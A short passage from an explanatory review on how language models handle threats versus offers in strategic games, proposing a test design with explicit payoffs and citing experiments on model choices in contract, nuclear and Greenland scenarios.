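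None of these studies gave models the threat game. A direct test would state the payoffs, vary the chance of the harm above and below two-thirds, and tell the target whether the threatener could still back down. It could also vary whether later threateners would learn of the target's response, since their knowing can make refusal worthwhile even when giving in would leave the target better off in the short term. Models can handle problems of this kind when the payoffs are explicit. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, most models chose the action with the highest payoff once they had signed a contract. In the nuclear and Greenland games, models had to work out the payoffs from a story, so an odd choice could come from poor strategy, unusual values or a different reading of the story.

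A model that tries to accept trades and refuse blackmail has to tell the two apart. Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond address this in *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, which was forthcoming in late 2026.
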